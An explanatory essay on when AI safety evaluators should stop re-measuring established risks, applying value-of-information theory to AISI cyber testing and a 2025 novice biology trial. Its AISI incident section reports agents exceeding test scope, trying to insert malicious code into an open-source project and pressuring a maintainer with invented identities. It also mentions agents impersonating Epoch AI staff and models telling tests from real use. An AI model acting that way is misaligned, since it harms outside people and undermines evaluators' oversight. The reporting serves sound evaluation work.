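# When an evaluator should stop measuring a risk that is already established

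## Established risks, and what it costs to keep measuring them

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that might cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. An evaluator is any person or organization that runs these tests, whether inside the company that built the model, in government or independently. New models arrive every few months, so evaluators repeatedly have to decide whether to test a new model for a danger that the last several all showed, when nobody expects this one to differ. Running the test again takes people and computing that could be used to examine a danger no one has studied.

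Cyberattacks are a current example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent much of 2026 testing one model after another for hacking ability. It reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better at simulated multi-step attacks, and soon afterwards that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of those simulations from start to finish. By July, AISI was comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. It estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The later tests showed how much better the leading models were getting and how fast others were catching up, but AISI had little need of them to establish that leading models can hack. Whether the extra information was worth the effort depends on who would act differently because of it.

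### Who evaluates, and who uses the results

Developers test their own models before release. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has over 100 technical staff and priority access to the best models. Its job is to inform governments. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not aim to set rules for developers, but it hopes its work will feed into later technical standards. Companies use its findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Safeguards are measures that keep a capable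 model from being misused, such as filters, monitoring and limits on access.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It works through voluntary agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 that allow the government to evaluate their models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Older agreements with Anthropic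 and OpenAI continue in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre a mandate to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This mandate probably leads a small staff to focus on dangers that somebody has already demonstrated.

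Outside government, the best-known evaluator is METR, a research organisation that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Those companies have also given it access to their models and tokens, the units they use to meter usage. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, while questions remain about the field's independence and the state of its science.

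The results inform four kinds of decision. Developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Developers and governments decide who may have access to it. Legislators decide what the law should require, and Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal duties.

The design of a test should depend on which of these decisions it serves. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to name the decision before they design anything. They then set out a threat model, a specific account of who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what help from an AI system. In one of the paper's threat models, AI lifts cybersecurity experts to a level that only states had reached before; in another, developers with no security background build automated attack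 tools. Both involve uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, but they involve different people, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. The evaluator uses the threat model to work out which abilities would make a critical difference to an attacker, and then how much of such an ability is dangerous. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on that level while they design the test, because an argument about it after the results are in does much more damage.

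An evaluator who starts from the decision can also see what to leave out. In Gekker and colleagues' running example, an official must decide whether to allow deployment of a system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. She cares only about the coming year and her own jurisdiction. If her jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluator doesn't need to build a nuclear scenario. By the same reasoning, the evaluator can drop a test if the official has already made up her mind.

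### Three senses of "established"

For planning tests, an established risk is best defined as one for which the evidence is strong enough that the decision-maker already acts as if it is real and has chosen her precautions. People sometimes use the term to mean only that the risk exists, because someone has seen the harm happen or has seen a model do what would cause it. They may also mean that its size is known, with decent figures for how often the harm occurs and how bad it is.

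A risk's existence, its size and the decision about how to respond are often not settled in that order. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies made that decision without having shown that the uplift existed, let alone measured it. Criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, by contrast, is well documented, but systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain scarce.

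A study of how much AI-assisted fraud there is might be very useful, but another study of whether it happens would have almost no value. In the biology case, an experiment could still show whether the uplift was real, but it would change what the companies do only if some possible result could lead them to relax or tighten their safeguards.

It can be sensible to act before the evidence is in. An evaluator assigns some probability to a harm before a test, and the result raises or lowers it. The decision-maker has an action threshold, which is the probability of harm above which taking a precaution is better than not taking it. When the precaution has few drawbacks and the harm would be grave, the threshold is low, so a developer may reasonably act on suspicion alone.

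When a risk is already well established, repeating a test for it may not change the decision about safeguards. In an invented example, a model with a certain ability would cause harm if released without safeguards, and a run of earlier findings leads the evaluator to think it 95% likely that a new model has the ability. The test flags 90% of models with the ability and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 950 would have the ability, and the test would flag 855 of them and miss 95. Of the 50 without it, the test would flag 5 and clear 45. A flagged model therefore has the ability with a probability of 855 in 860, or over 99%, and a cleared model still has it with a probability of 95 in 140, or about 68%. A developer that keeps safeguards on whenever the probability is above 10% would keep them on after either result.

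Real tests may be less reassuring than this one. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A clean result would then lower the probability by even less.

The arithmetic covers only one decision, though. A developer that has decided to have safeguards may still be undecided about how strong they should be. A legislator weighing a permanent duty on every company also has a different threshold from a developer choosing filters for one model, so a risk can be established for the developer and open for the legislator. A settled decision can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed. Someone who wants to keep testing an established risk can fairly cite the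 danger of entrenching a bad measure, but she should then be able to name the measure she thinks might be wrong.

### What a measurement costs

Money and computing are the most visible costs. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheaper tests may understate what models can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A fair test tends to need more computing as models take on longer tasks, so an evaluator cannot assume that last year's test will cost the same this year. If the evaluator keeps the budget fixed, the result may be too low.

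Skilled staff are harder to get than computing power. AISI has about a hundred technical staff, a large group for the field, and in 2026 they published on cyberattacks, biology, sabotage by AI systems and the monitoring of AI agents, among many other topics. CAISSI has to cover its own list of topics with an eighth of the money, and ABC News reported departures there, including one director who lost the job within days of being hired and another who resigned after a few months. Laboratory trials with human participants take up even more people. When a team like this repeats a test, it mostly gives up the other work its best specialists would have done.

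Measuring an established risk also takes up calendar time. Evaluations before release have to fit between when a model is ready to test and when its developer wants to sell it, and two tests that need the same specialists in those weeks cannot both run. METR has tried assessing whole companies instead of timing evaluations to releases. Its first risk report examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, without tying it to public releases, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This removes the release deadline, but a finding may come too late to affect any particular release. The arrangement therefore suits questions about how a company runs its models better than questions about whether to release one.

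The remaining drawback of continued measurement is that testing a dangerous ability can itself do damage. Until the summer of 2026, this was easy to treat as a minor concern.

### The AISI incident and the pause

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The data came from a routine exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). Staff were comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network on which models attempt attacks, with a new one. They ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in total. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own. To measure their full ability, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, both of which were common practice among evaluators.

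In 10 of the 122 runs, agents trying to complete the task went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm in the outside world, but judged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

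These figures don't reliably show how often agents do this. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were sound. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The disruption began at once. AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and shut off internal access to its most capable models. Its staff then had to review every run, warn GitHub (the platform where much of this had happened) and the people affected, and begin auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that no one had noticed. They also started to arrange an outside review by METR. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and several of its teams turned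 to security work with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments.

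A comparison of two test ranges, on a danger that AISI had already found many times, thus disrupted its most sensitive cyber work for about two months. It is not clear that this is a reason to test established risks less. The disruption happened partly because AISI had treated another risk as settled. Its staff had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and AISI conceded that they did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. The exercise also produced a new finding, since AISI had never before seen agents try to manipulate real people in this way. In September the institute followed up with a purpose-built evaluation, listed among its publications, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than earlier OpenAI models had. That study ran in simulation and could have been done without a live incident if someone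 had thought of the question.

Other evaluators have had similar trouble. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, but reached no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026). The evaluator and the developer bear the computing bills, staff time and delay, and can weigh them against what they hope to learn, but the maintainer who turned down the malicious code had no say in whether the test was worth running.

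## How to calculate what one more measurement is worth

An evaluator can usually estimate how much staff time and computing a test will use and how much delay it will cause. To decide whether to run it, she also needs to estimate what the result will be worth, in the same units. Decision analysts call this the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

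The method took its modern form in the 1960s. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reprinted in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer set out to use probability and utility to determine how much sampling is worth paying for. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard worked out how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest competing bid before naming its own price.

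### The action threshold

Weather forecasters use a simple version called the cost-loss model. A decision-maker can take a precaution that costs C. If she doesn't take it, she loses L if the harm occurs, which has probability p. Her average loss is then pL, so she should take the precaution when p is greater than C/L, her action threshold.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard to a new model. The safeguard costs 10 units (£1 million) and is fully effective. If the model has a certain dangerous ability and the developer releases it unprotected, the loss is 100 units (£10 million). The safeguard is worth its cost if the probability that the model has the ability is above a threshold of 10/100, or 10%. The loss, L, should include harm to outsiders as well as to the developer, because a developer that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too high.

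### The most that any test could be worth

Without further evidence, the developer picks whichever option is cheaper on average and expects to pay min(C, pL), the smaller of the two amounts. With an infallible test, it would pay for the safeguard only when the model was dangerous, and so would expect to pay pC. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

EVPI = min(C, pL) − pC

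If the developer thinks the model is 5% likely to be dangerous, it will release without the safeguard and expect to lose 5. A perfect test would cut that expected loss to 0.5, so the EVPI is 4.5. At 10%, the developer is indifferent because the expected loss is 10 with or without the safeguard. A perfect test would cut it to 1, so the EVPI is 9. At 95%, the developer will use the safeguard. A perfect test would let it skip the safeguard only in the one case in 20 where the model is harmless, so the EVPI is 0.5.

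The EVPI is the most that any study could be worth, and an evaluator can calculate it without knowing anything about the test. At 95%, it is 0.5 units (£50,000). If every possible study costs more than that, she can drop the question for this decision without designing one.

### What an imperfect test is worth

For a real test, the corresponding figure is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). To calculate it, the evaluator lists the possible results, works out what the decision-maker would do after each, and compares the average loss with and without the test.

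Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and is run on 1,000 models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous. Of the 100 dangerous models, the test flags 80 and misses 20. Of the 900 safe ones, it flags 180 and clears 720. A flagged model has an 80 in 260 (31%) chance of being dangerous, so the developer will use the safeguard. A cleared model has a 20 in 740 (2.7%) chance, so the developer won't use it. The safeguards cost 2,600 and the 20 missed models cost 2,000, or 4.6 per model in total. Without the test, the cost was 10 per model, so the EVSI is 5.4 per model.

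If the developer starts out 95% sure that a model is dangerous, this test can't change its decision, just as the more accurate one in the earlier example couldn't. Out of 1,000 such models, the test clears 190 dangerous ones and 40 safe ones, so a cleared model still has an 83% chance of being dangerous. The developer pays 10 for the safeguard after either result, so the EVSI is zero. The test does move the developer's estimate from 95% to either 83% or 99%, but as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows with an exercise, a signal can shift someone's beliefs and have no value for a particular decision.

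The evaluator can also calculate how strong a clean result would have to be to change the decision. At 95%, the odds that the model is dangerous are 19 to 1, and at the threshold they are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. To bring the odds from 19 to 1 to below 1 to 9, a clean result needs a likelihood ratio below 1/171. This test's clean result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. A test that clears 80% of safe models would have to catch more than 99.5% of dangerous ones to get below 1/171.

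| Chance the model is dangerous | Choice without a test | Chance after a flag | Chance after a clean result | EVPI | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No safeguard | 4% | 0.3% | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5% | No safeguard | 17% | 1.3% | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| 10% | Either | 31% | 2.7% | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| 20% | Safeguard | 50% | 6% | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | Safeguard | 80% | 20% | 5.0 | 0 |
| 95% | Safeguard | 99% | 83% | 0.5 | 0 |

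The net benefit of a study is its EVSI minus its cost. If this test costs 2 units, it has a net benefit of 3.4 when the chance of danger is 10% and a net loss of 0.3 when the chance is 5%. The test costs less than the EVPI of 4.5 even in the 5% case, so a study whose cost is below that ceiling still needs the EVSI calculation.

Health economists make this calculation for proposed trials. Breeze, Pidd and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective*, compared 24 designs for a trial of an online programme that helps people keep weight off. They simulated 3,000 possible outcomes of each trial and estimated how much value per patient the results would add to the health service's funding decision. They multiplied that value by the number of patients over ten years and subtracted the cost of the trial. Half the designs were worth more than they cost. The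 best, a two-year trial with 2,000 people from all the weight-loss services, would cost £2.6 million and have a net benefit of about £13 million. The same trial among people leaving a diabetes remission programme had almost the same value per patient (£20.15 against £20.47), but only 960 people a year would be eligible, so it would lose £2.4 million. By the same reasoning, an evaluator can justify a much larger study when the result informs the rules for a whole class of AI models than when it bears on a single release.

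### Why value peaks near the threshold

Both the EVPI and the EVSI are highest when the starting probability of danger is exactly 10%, the threshold at which the developer has most trouble choosing. The imperfect test has value only when the starting probability is between 2.7% and 31%, because outside that range no single result can move the probability across the threshold. The developer is least sure about the danger at 50%, but the test is worth nothing there, because even a clean result leaves the chance of danger at 20%, twice the threshold. Evaluators therefore should not choose what to study by how unsure they are about it or how dangerous it is.

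A test can be worth less when the danger is greater. If the harm would cause a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for keeping the safeguard falls to 1%. A developer that starts with a 10% estimate of the risk will then keep the safeguard even after a clean result, because the remaining 2.7% risk is still above the threshold. The test's value therefore drops from 5.4 to zero. An evaluator who puts most of her effort into the gravest risk may be studying the one that everybody already has the most reason to act on without her results.

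*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) shows the same pattern in a decision about decaffeinated coffee. A regulator has to decide whether to allow dichloromethane, a solvent that may cause cancer. The solvent carries an expected lifetime risk of 21 in a million, and the substitute process a risk of 8.3 in a million, so the regulator should ban the solvent. Perfect information about the solvent would reduce the expected risk by a further 6.8 in a million. If the substitute were ten times safer, this figure would fall to about 0.5, and if it were a hundred times safer, to less than 0.03. The uncertainty about the solvent would be unchanged, but the case for banning it would be so strong that research would be unlikely to overturn it.

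The coffee example also shows why the largest uncertainty may be the wrong one to study. The regulator knows least about how potent a carcinogen the solvent is, and knowing this perfectly would be worth four times as much as knowing perfectly how much solvent remains in the coffee. But potency is very hard to measure. With the illustrative measurement errors that Hammitt and Shlyakhter assumed, a study of the residue was worth about a hundred times as much as a study of potency, though other errors would give a different factor. An evaluator faces the same trade-off when she chooses between a vague but important question, such as how a model would behave over months of use, and a narrower one that her tests can answer.

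Breeze and colleagues' figures also fit the pattern. A trial was worth most per patient, up to £29, among people leaving a diabetes prevention programme, where the online programme had a 65% chance of being cost-effective. It was worth least, from about £7, among people leaving a digital weight-loss service, where the chance was 80%.

### Several tests together

A test that is worth nothing alone may be worth something as part of a series. When the chance of danger is 95%, one clean result can't change the developer's decision, but four clean results from four tests would lower that chance to 7%. If the developer drops the safeguard only when all four are clean, the tests together are worth only about 0.07 units, and even that assumes they are independent. Four runs of the same test on the same model are likely to share blind spots, in which case the later runs add much less.

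The effect is larger near the threshold. At 10%, the first test is worth 5.4 and a second identical one adds nothing, because if the two disagree they cancel out and return the developer to 10%, where it is indifferent. A third test breaks the tie, and three tests together are worth 7.1. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes a similar case in which a second observation adds no value. An evaluator who stopped as soon as the next test looked worthless would miss the extra 1.7 units, so she should value a planned series as a whole.

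*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) finds that the promise of free information later can make it worthwhile to gather more now. In the example, if another institute will publish its own test, the developer's second test becomes useful, because the two laboratories' results can now break each other's ties. But once several laboratories have each found the same danger, another result from any of them will seldom change what anyone does.

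### Choices with more than two options

So far the developer has had a yes-or-no choice. Real safeguards vary in strength, and a yes-or-no model can leave out a good reason to keep measuring.

Suppose the model is still 95% likely to be dangerous, but with an 85% chance of a moderate ability and a 10% chance of a severe one. The full safeguard costs 10 and stops the harm from either. A basic safeguard costs 4 and stops only the harm from a moderate ability. Without more evidence, the developer should buy the full safeguard, because the basic one has an expected cost of 14 (its price of 4 plus a 10% chance of losing 100). Perfect information would lower the average cost from 10 to 4.4, so the EVPI is 5.6, eleven times what it was when the only choice was whether to have a safeguard.

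Adding the basic safeguard as an option gives the developer a reason to test for severity. A test that separates severe models from the rest, with the same 80% detection rate and 20% false alarm rate, has an EVSI of 2.4 because the developer would switch to the basic safeguard after a clean result and keep the full one after a flag. Repeating the old test, which only detects whether the model is dangerous at all, would still have an EVSI of zero. A clean result on that test would leave a 9% chance that the model is severe, which is too high to justify switching to the basic safeguard.

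Ecologists tend to believe that new data are vital and are surprised when the calculation gives a low value. In *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) calculated the value of information in simulated decision problems. With two possible actions and two possible states of the world, information was worth nothing half the time, because one action was at least as good as the other in both states. On average, the value rose as they added states and actions. Randomly generated problems aren't a sample of real ones, but the result is a reason not to read too much into a zero from a two-by-two table.

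A test can also be valuable because it informs a second decision-maker. Suppose that a permanent duty on every company would cost 90 units and prevent a harm of 100. A legislator would then vote for the duty only if she put the chance of danger above 90%. She too puts it at 95%, so she would vote for the duty, but a clean test result would lower her estimate to 83% and she would vote against it. The test is therefore worth 1.7 units to her, although it was worth nothing to the developer. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) covers the general case, in which adding a further decision to an existing one makes information more valuable.

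The calculation can differ for groups that decide together, because their members may start with different views. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) argue from theory and experiments that when a group disagrees and expects public information to reduce the disagreement, its members vote for that information more readily than their own willingness to pay would suggest. A board split over a safeguard may therefore have a use for a test that no member would pay for alone. This reason does not apply if all the members already favour the safeguard.

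### Good's theorem

None of the values in the table is negative, because free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and reconstructs the proof.

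In the example, with a 10% chance of danger, a result that flags the model contributes 2.6 to the expected loss if the developer uses the safeguard and 8 if it doesn't. A result that clears the model contributes 7.4 with the safeguard and 2 without it. A developer that chooses before seeing the result has to take the same action in both cases, so its expected loss is 10 either way (2.6 + 7.4 or 8 + 2). A developer that chooses afterwards can use the safeguard only if the test flags the model, which lowers the expected loss to 2.6 + 2 = 4.6. Choosing after the result can't raise the expected loss, because the developer could still take the same action whatever the result. It lowers the expected loss only if some possible result would make the original choice a mistake.

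The theorem is about expected value, so true evidence can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7, so she plans to stay in. She then learns that it isn't raining, goes out, and finds that it is windy. She gets 6 when she could have had 8. Before she learned anything, sun and wind were equally likely, and the 6 she could gain by going out in sun outweighed the 2 she could lose in wind.

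Pettigrew also sets out the theorem's conditions. Learning the evidence must be free, and the decision-maker must maximise expected utility and update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. What she learns must be true, and she must know in advance all the possible results, exactly one of which will occur. The theorem fails in some other theories of rational choice, including evidential decision theory, in which a person judges an action partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion false as Good stated it. But according to Wheeler, Bayesians have traditionally held that in every supposed exception, learning only appears to be free.

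Testing often has obvious drawbacks for an evaluator, as AISI's cyber exercise showed, so Good's theorem doesn't imply that one more test can't hurt. It does support reading existing results, which takes very little effort.

The theorem also relies on the decision-maker's own estimate of how good the test is. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% estimate that the model is dangerous and believes the test catches 80% of dangerous models. In fact, it catches only 10%, because models have learned to recognise it. The developer will still drop the safeguard after a clean result, but its true average loss will be 10.9, compared with 10 without testing. In this example, the test does harm whenever its true detection rate is below 20%. Bengio and colleagues' warning that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use is therefore a reason to check the test itself before repeating it.

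### Guesses, missing options and overconfidence

All of these calculations start from a probability that somebody has to estimate. Nobody has a table of how often new AI models turn out to be dangerous, so a figure like 95% is a judgement. Health economists have a similar difficulty, although their field is much older. Breeze and colleagues took their starting estimates from four experts in a four-hour workshop, and said that a larger and longer workshop would have given them more confidence.

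When the inputs are guesses, the usual response is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and checking whether the conclusion changes. In the example it often doesn't. With a threshold of 10%, the test is worth nothing at any starting probability above 31%, so two experts who put the risk at 40% and 95% should agree not to run it. The cost of the safeguard is also a guess, but at a starting probability of 95%, a clean result could make the developer drop the safeguard only if it cost more than 82 of the 100 units at stake. An evaluator can therefore be badly wrong about both numbers and still be right to stop. If the conclusion does change within an input's plausible range, the evaluator knows which guess needs more work. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a formal version of this, which uses the value of perfect information about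 one input to measure how sensitive the conclusions are to it.

Sensitivity analysis can't find an option that nobody has put on the list. If the evaluator in the graded example had never heard of the basic safeguard, she could have varied every other number and still concluded that a test of severity was pointless. The best remedy is to ask the decision-makers what else they might do, such as delay the release or restrict access.

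The most serious objection to this calculation is that overconfidence can distort it, particularly for risks that people regard as established. Someone who is certain that a model is dangerous will calculate that every further test is worthless, and the calculation will look rigorous. Hammitt and Shlyakhter make this point about estimates with no range around them, which always give further measurement a value of zero. They also cite evidence that people's ranges are much too narrow. When people gave ranges that should have contained the truth 98% of the time, between 20% and 45% of the true values typically fell outside.

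Hammitt and Shlyakhter tested the effect of overconfidence on 382 official forecasts, made in the 1980s, of American energy demand in 1990. Knowing the true figures would have been worth 668 times as much as the forecasters' stated uncertainty implied. Most of that gap came from 67 very bad forecasts, and without them the factor was about 15. Neither factor applies to a decision about safeguards. In the energy calculation, the loss grows with the square of the error, so huge errors dominate the result. A developer with a yes-or-no choice loses nothing by believing 95% when the right figure is 60%, but does lose if the right figure is 25%, because the test would then have been worth 1.5 units. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also construct a case in which overconfidence makes information look more valuable than it is, so no single correction is safe to apply every time.

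People also err in the other direction. WHU's *Why do we continue gathering so much superfluous information* describes an experiment in which participants could decide on what they knew or pay for more information of known quality. They bought too much, mainly because they overrated how good the additional information would be. Askell (2017), in *The Moral Value of Information*, argues that we often undervalue new information, and distinguishes probabilities by their resilience. A probability that rests on little evidence has low resilience, meaning that new evidence could easily move it. A 95% from one informal trial should worry an evaluator more than a 95% from a dozen consistent results, even though both enter the formula as the same number.

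A simple check catches many of these mistakes. Before running a test, the evaluator writes down each possible result and asks the decision-maker what she would do after each one. If the answers are all the same, and the test isn't part of a series that could change them, the evaluator shouldn't run it for that decision. The check needs no exact probabilities, and it gives the decision-maker a chance to mention an option the evaluator hadn't thought of. It can also expose a misunderstanding. For example, a developer at 95% might answer that it would drop the safeguard after one clean result. Either its threshold is far higher than the evaluator assumed, or it is about to read far too much into the test. The evaluator would want to know which before running it.

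Before running another test, the evaluator should ask what specific result would change a decision, because once a result exists it is easy to think of a use for it. An answer like "if fewer than one in ten novices succeeded, we would remove the filter" is specific enough, unlike "it would inform our thinking." It shows that the test has some value, but she still has to estimate how likely that result is and how much the change would save, then weigh that against the cost of the test and the other risks her team could study in the same weeks. If no result would change a decision, she can stop until a new model or a new option gives her reason to ask again.

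## What one laboratory trial of AI help in biology changed

Evaluators seldom find out how much a result changed the views of the people it was meant to inform. A 2025 laboratory trial of whether AI models help beginners do biology is an exception. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what the trial would find and how likely they thought a catastrophic outbreak was. Three months later it told them the result and asked again, and 65 replied.

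### The trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that the participants worked without guidance for eight weeks, from June to August 2025, on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. The scientists who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

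Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The trial also found weaker signs that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have no effect or lower the success rate.

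The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected and the success rate was only about 6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing the result at that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% succeeding with AI. They would have needed more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance.

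The result still surprised people because AI models had done so well on tests. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners at a laboratory bench couldn't tell when a model was wrong or didn't know what to ask next. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model, and the heaviest users did no better than the rest at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. An evaluator would not have learned any of this by running another written test on the next model.

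The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti estimates that two well-known written biology tests cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. A written test is easy to run again on a new model, but Righetti notes that models now beat most of these tests within months, and after that a high score can't rule out a risk. Finding people for the trial was harder than finding money. Four people worked on it for over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks it ran.

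### How far the forecasts moved

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median respondent expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but an evaluator who needs a starting probability might benefit from asking good forecasters as well as experts in the field.

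Respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered both surveys, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it.

It is hard to say how much of this the trial caused. Respondents saw one another's forecasts along with the result, and no comparison group saw the forecasts alone. Opinions ended up much closer together, which might have happened just from seeing the other forecasts. Rounding also matters at this scale, since a reported fall from 0.3% to 0.2% could be anything from almost zero to nearly 0.2 percentage points.

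The data warranted a roughly small shift in the forecasts. Of the nine successes, four were with AI and five without. Given that total, this split is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds of success, and nearly five times as likely as if AI has the larger effect that the median respondent had expected. That is decent evidence about what novices can do in a laboratory, but an outbreak depends on much else. Respondents cut their forecasts of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their forecasts of an outbreak.

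Parry and colleagues then asked respondents how they would estimate outbreak risk if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if the result resembled the original trial's, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group succeeded and still only 5% of the others, and 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded.

So a repeat of the trial could change the forecasters' views a good deal, but they did not expect it to. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a range equal to about one person in a group of 77. They agreed this closely even though most of them had just overestimated the AI group, typically by a factor of five.

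### What the shift was worth

A lower estimate of the same risk is worth something only if somebody acts on it. If an outbreak of this kind costs $1 trillion, lowering its estimated probability by 0.1 percentage points takes $1 billion off the expected loss. That $1 billion is not a return on the $1.9 million the trial cost, because the trial itself made nobody safer.

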